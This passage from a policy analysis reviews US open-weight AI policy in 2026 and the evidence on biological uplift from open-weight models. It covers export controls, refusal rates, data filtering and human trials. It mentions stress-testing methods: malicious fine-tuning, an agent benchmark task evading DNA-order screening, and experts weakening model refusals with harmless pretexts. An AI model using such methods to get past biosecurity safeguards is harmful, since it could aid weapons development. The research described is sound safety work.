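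Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency based on American press accounts, adds that officials might review exempt models later if their abilities improved sharply. This resembles NTIA's "not now, but perhaps later" position, except that NTIA wanted the government to decide in advance what would justify a change. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework does this. It was still unpublished when Conner (2026) reviewed it in *The Many Open Questions* in October, and it remained unclear which models it covered.

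If the reports are right, the exemption departs from NTIA's advice. NTIA had wanted the government to decide which models it should test before developers published the weights. Under the framework, an American company could publish weights without officials asking to test them first. There is a reasonable case for concentrating on closed models while they are the most capable, but a review before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for an equally capable hosted one, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

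### Restricting models without settled rules

The government also showed that it could act quickly against particular models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) names them as Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

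About two months had passed since the announcement that first alarmed officials. That is shorter than any of the lags CAISI measured, so a government that moved this fast might act before an open-weight model caught up. But an order to an open-weight developer would have to arrive before the weights went online, because the developer could not withdraw them afterward the way Anthropic could switch off its hosted service.

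The legality of such an order is also uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules were "a strained fit" for Anthropic's hosted models, and the control category that might have offered a clearer basis no longer existed. Open weights pose a further problem because the rules exclude published technology. Commerce could argue that weights remain subject to control until a developer publishes them, but a developer could reply that the exclusion exists to let people publish. NTIA had largely left the question of legal authority to others, and two years later nobody had settled it.

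The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now controls the release of leading models in practice. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a wider launch in July. The Center is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI also publicly attributed the delay to the government.

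The administration held back models from two of the largest American developers, which suggests that federal policy was not simply hands-off. It held them back because of hacking, without public criteria, and did this only with closed models. The government therefore developed some capacity to restrict AI while leaving open weights alone.

Companies were worried about possible restrictions on open weights. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes a July 2026 open letter whose signatories argued that limits could undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems. NTIA's own point about foreign releases had become a much stronger objection to restrictions by 2026, because Chinese companies had released most of the best open-weight models.

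### Changes at CAISI and in Congress

NTIA's plan depended on expert staff who could assess evidence, and by the autumn of 2026 there were doubts about CAISI's stability and independence. In an August letter to Commerce, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked about press reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and blocked it from publishing assessments. He also complained that it had no permanent director. His questions were based on news reports, not established findings, and CAISI did publish the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments that summer.

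PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI appears to be CAISI under another new name. Closer contact with the White House could help the centre get its warnings heard, but it could also make outsiders less willing to trust a finding that a politically favoured model is safe or that a rival's is dangerous.

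Congress had not filled the gap. The Congressional Research Service listed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft on security testing for leading models. The Center for American Progress described two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to govern the most capable models. It also wanted any federal restriction on a model, including an open-weight one, to be disclosed and subject to court review.

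Open weights received much less attention than the dispute over Anthropic's models. In August the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security, and *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that open-weight AI was not among them. A month later, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) said that surprisingly little attention had gone to what the government should do about such models. Hedlin wanted the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, another policy that NTIA's three options did not really include.

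Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported after the November elections that Democrats would take over the majority in January 2027. WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, told companies to expect more congressional oversight of AI early in the new Congress. Neither source mentions a plan for open weights or biological testing, and Trump could veto a new law. More oversight could at least reveal what the unpublished framework contains and whether the government's biological tests have any consequences.

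### What became of each recommendation

The table compares the main parts of the advice in NTIA's report with the position in late 2026.

| NTIA's advice | Position in late 2026 | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Do not restrict open weights for now | Followed by both administrations | No restriction |
| Encourage audits and disclosure, and compel them if appropriate | Voluntary | Some tests, with few published results |
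| Keep a set of risks, indicators and thresholds | A classified threshold for hacking | No published threshold |
| Measure how far open models lag behind closed ones | Done for overall ability and hacking | No published estimate |
| Build expert staff | Built, but with doubts about stability and independence | Several agencies take part in testing |
| Be ready to restrict models or use other measures | Restrictions used on closed models, without public criteria | DNA screening recommended; no clear process for restricting weights |

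Federal policy would probably have avoided restrictions even without NTIA's report. Export rules already excluded published technology, industry opposed limits, and competition with China gave both administrations a reason to support American open models. The report gave opponents of restrictions an official source to quote, as Representative Lofgren did when she argued against California's bill in 2024. This is evidence that the report influenced a debate, but not that it changed federal policy.

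Monitoring open models was harder to sustain than leaving them unrestricted, because it needed staff, money, cooperation from companies and a decision about when to intervene. The government made substantial progress where a particular model had alarmed officials, which is why its arrangements for hacking are much more developed than those for biology. NTIA had wanted to avoid this pattern by choosing indicators and responses before an emergency. For biological weapons, the government kept the permissive default that NTIA recommended but did not publicly decide what evidence would justify ending it.

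## Has later evidence on open-weight models met the report's conditions for acting?

NTIA set no threshold for acting, but anyone can apply its indicators to later research. By late 2026, the best closed models had been outscoring virologists on written tests for more than a year. Open-weight models were some months behind the best closed models, and there was no reliable way to keep open weights safe. Yet in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models were no more likely to finish the work than novices with only the internet.

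### The warning from closed models

In biology, the early warning that NTIA hoped to get from closed models came in the spring and summer of 2025.

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outscored 94 percent of the virologists on questions matched to their specialities.

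Developers began to take precautions at about the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon. In July OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which its policy requires strong safeguards. Neither company had shown that its model would enable a novice to make a weapon. Anthropic continued its precautions in 2026, applying protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of how models handle dangerous biological questions.

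Scores have kept rising. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every expert who had taken the virology test, and did the same on two related tests.

### How much time the warning gave

NTIA had expected a policymaking runway of "months or years". Recent measurements are all in months.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months in October 2025, based on an index combining many tests of general ability. It later put the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a longer lag on private tests than on public ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a separate estimate for hacking.

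| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. Developers can tune a model to a public test more easily than to a private one, and public test questions can leak into training data.

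No regular estimate exists for biology, but published scores allow a rough one. Reflection AI, an American company, published its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026 with its first open-weight model. The technical report compares 13 open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, on SecureBio's tests. Two of the tests appear to match ones that SecureBio gave GPT-5.5.

| Test | Score that beats a typical expert | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
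|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Rare, advanced biology | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

On the molecular biology test, Kimi K3 overtook GPT-5.5 about three months after GPT-5.5's release. On the advanced biology test, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2, which had come out seven months before Kimi K3 and scored 56.2 percent on the questions it agreed to answer. The lag in biology could therefore be as short as three months or longer than seven, depending on the test. These are only two tests, and Reflection AI and SecureBio may have graded the free-form answers differently.

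The lag can also be measured from the release of the models that first worried their developers. On Epoch AI's index, a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 two months after Opus 4 was released. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5, which OpenAI had also treated as "High" in biology, eight months after GPT-5's release. The index covers general ability and has wide margins of error, so this does not prove that either open-weight model was as good at biology. But if a government had started work on a rule when the developers first raised concerns, and had taken as long as NTIA's nine-month inquiry, it would probably have finished after open-weight models had caught up.

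### Tests of open-weight models

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it made the most direct attempt to measure what someone could do with altered weights. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. For biology, they gave it web browsing and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train it on tasks related to creating a threat.

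The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below "High". It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because it accounts for what users can do after release. It is close to what OpenAI and SecureBio proposed to the government in 2024. But o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on the virology test, so whether the result is reassuring depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for "High" and whether its researchers tried as hard as a well-funded attacker would.

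There is no comparable public study of the strongest Chinese models. Reflection AI's comparison is the most complete account of their biological knowledge. All 13 models in it, including gpt-oss-120b, which was more than a year old, beat the expert scores for molecular biology and for laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. On the pathogen test, the lowest model score was 48 percent, compared with 31 percent for the experts.

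In one of the computer tasks in ABC-Bench, an AI agent tries to get hazardous genetic sequences past software that screens DNA orders. The best open-weight model averaged 46 out of 100. The test used only ten sequences, other AI models graded it, and nobody placed an order, so the score does not show that a supplier would be fooled. The result is still worrying because many people on both sides of the 2024 inquiry were counting on DNA screening to work whichever model an attacker used. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends suppressing this ability in all models and taking particular care to safeguard open weights.

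Open-weight models also refuse less often than closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports tests of 52 models on 398 questions they should refuse. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all of them, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Reflection AI later measured higher rates for three American open-weight models, including 65 percent for its own Beam and 61 percent for gpt-oss-120b. None of the other ten exceeded 36 percent. Among the Chinese models that CAISI tested, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions least often.

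These figures are better evidence of how careful a developer was than of how dangerous a model is once somebody removes the refusals.

### Safeguards that survive release

Since users can train refusals away, researchers have tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to put the knowledge back by further training.

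The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the most encouraging result so far for people who want both open weights and biosecurity. But filtering alone does not make an open-weight model safe. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. They were also small. A much larger model may be able to infer some of the missing information from the ordinary biology it has learned, which the experiment could not test.

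Filtering looks less effective for models trained on genetic sequences than for language models. Wei and colleagues (2025) built BioRiskEval, a set of tests of whether filtering keeps knowledge out of biological models, and found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. Maiwald and colleagues (2026) found much the same for protein models. One possible reason is that a language model has to relearn a subject from scattered documents, while databases keep viral sequences together in a form ready for training.

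Developers don't always use the method. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but put off filtering for specific harms until future models.

### Biological design tools

The Arc Institute released Evo 2, the successor to Evo, in February 2025. The institute again left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on them. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so it would have met the size requirement in Biden's revoked executive order. Evo 2 was one of the models that BioRiskEval tested, so its exclusions have the weakness just described.

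A month later the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the study Biden had ordered in 2023. Its committee concluded that the design tools of the time could help design simpler structures, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus. It thought the data needed to train a tool to do so did not exist, and that physically making anything would remain a bottleneck. It therefore advised the government to watch for new datasets that might make such training possible, an early-warning indicator that NTIA had not suggested.

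Part of that conclusion was soon out of date. In September 2025 King and colleagues, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses are very small, are harmless to people, and have close relatives that biologists know extremely well. The result does not show that the same method works for human viruses. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models trained on DNA and RNA, found that such models did worse on viruses unlike those in their training data, and that a sequence they rated as likely would not necessarily function.

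The tools have improved, but predicting how a dangerous virus behaves is still hard. Experts are the most able to benefit. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts try far more designs, and could also help people undo the safeguards on open-weight biological models. SecureBio now tests how well language models use design tools, the combination Elizabeth Seger feared. GPT-5.5 refused so many of the tasks that its result was hard to interpret.

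Many of the most capable tools are still released openly from the start. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Webster et al., 2025) rated 23 percent of the leading tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes an alternative to both secrecy and full release, in which a growing number of companies offer biological design through a website or API but keep the weights private.

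### Trials with people

Two trials published in February 2026 were much more informative than the small experiments of early 2024, and at first sight they disagree.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports on novices who worked at a computer on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available.

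*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks, which used a harmless virus, together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

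| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not close to statistically significant. For growing cells, the difference fell just short of significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (p = 0.025). Participants with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect is probably positive but modest, though the data are also compatible with no effect or with more than a doubling.

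Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that more people would finish the core tasks, with 27 percent finishing in the AI group and 12 percent in the internet group. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trials' results are compatible because one measured answers and the other measured hands-on laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells in a dish look like, and 40 percent of participants with access to AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

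The organisers also supplied both groups with the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and kept the stages separate. An attacker would have to obtain everything and connect the stages, so success rates in the real world would probably be lower. The trial did not test whether a model helps with those extra steps, so the effect of AI in the real world could be smaller or larger.

Participants in the trial used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These ran without their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so they are a fair substitute for open-weight models of equal ability. But they date from mid-2025, and on Epoch AI's index the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores above every model available when the trial began. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers when people asked for help with assembling DNA. By November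 2026, Reflection AI had found three open-weight models that solved a related design exercise on every attempt they completed. Some of the novices' difficulties may therefore have come from the models and may have since shrunk.

Reflection AI ran the only recent human trial that used open-weight models. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which Gopal and colleagues had also chosen in 2023. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against a list of 14 elements.

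The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial cannot support that conclusion. It had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much model access helped. A biosecurity researcher would also want to understand the one high score. If one Beam user in ten could achieve a similar result, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Beam's refusals may also explain part of the difference, and anyone with the weights could remove them.

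### Are open weights riskier than closed models?

The best open-weight models still score somewhat lower than the best closed ones in most comparisons of biology knowledge. On ability alone, they would not meet NTIA's first condition.

In 2024, commenters replied that closed models are also easy to misuse. That reply is weaker now, because a few developers have closed models that refuse nearly all of SecureBio's dangerous questions, and they run further filters outside the model. Developers of closed models can also improve a model's safeguards after release. While SecureBio was finishing its study, Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 percent without it answering fewer harmless ones.

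Safeguards on closed models are far from perfect. During the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous questions. In the earlier test of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, SecureBio's experts could sometimes weaken refusals by giving a harmless reason for a request, and some refusals contained part of the answer. The first condition is probably met for the strongest open-weight models, but the margin is unmeasured because no study has compared how far the same people get with a guarded closed model and an unguarded open one.

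### Are they riskier than the internet?

For written and computer-based work, the evidence now meets NTIA's second condition. A fourfold gain in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, and open-weight models have scored about as well as closed ones on several of the relevant tests. However, no trial has yet compared an open-weight model directly with the internet.

The evidence on laboratory work does not meet the condition. The best estimate is that the models provide a modest benefit, but they may provide none. The laboratory trial detected no effect of mid-2025 models on the education indicator in NTIA's appendix.

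NTIA's 2024 statement that no model offered uplift over the internet therefore no longer holds for planning and design, though it may still be roughly right for laboratory work.

### Are new models riskier than those already released?

Developers now rely heavily on the third condition, that a new model must add to the risk from weights that are already public. OpenAI used this comparison for gpt-oss, which then became part of Meta's baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies releasing a coding model on the ground that it scored no higher in biology than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 models, including gpt-oss-120b and several newer and stronger ones, and called Beam's contribution to biological risk "immaterial".

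Each of these judgements may be correct. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the test of dangerous human pathogens, but by only 0.3 percentage points. Withholding it would have achieved very little because anyone could download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

But Epoch AI's scores for general ability show how far small steps of this kind can add up.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Confidence interval |
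|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's interval overlaps widely with the previous model's, so an official who compared each release with the last might have found no clear increase. But the first and last intervals do not overlap, and the total rise of 9.4 points is larger than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If biological ability has risen in a similar way, every release in the series could have failed to meet the third condition.

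The published evidence rarely meets the third condition when each model is considered separately, but it probably does when considered over a year or two, at least for knowledge and planning. NTIA did not say which period to use.

### Two readings of the evidence

People who think the threshold has been reached can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2025 that certain models were too risky to offer without special protections. Open-weight models have since reached similar or higher general ability, and users can remove any protections they come with. If the companies were right, it is hard to see why the same abilities should be acceptable without protections. SecureBio also argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" while capable and permissive open-weight models are free.

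The first step is the weak point. The companies acted because they could not rule the danger out. That is a sensible reason for a company to add a filter to its own product, but a weaker reason for a government to forbid publication, particularly a government that has to show a court that the harm is real.

On the other reading, a lack of laboratory skill still stops people. The models in the laboratory trial already outscored experts on written tests, yet about 95 percent of the people using them could not finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even with equipment and materials provided. Hong and colleagues conclude that test scores may overestimate how much models help in practice. If so, the rise in open-weight models' scores since then may matter much less than it appears to.

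The trial is good evidence about beginners using the models of mid-2025. It did not test the stronger models that anyone can now download, and it excluded people with more than two weeks' experience in the relevant laboratory methods. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that models can give more practical help. It found that models could write experimental protocols that worked in a laboratory, and that the best models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. A trained person may be able to use such advice where a novice cannot.

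The interpretation based on laboratory results is more convincing for a lone beginner, the case the executive order was meant to address. There is much less evidence about small groups with some training, so the warning from written tests deserves more weight for them.
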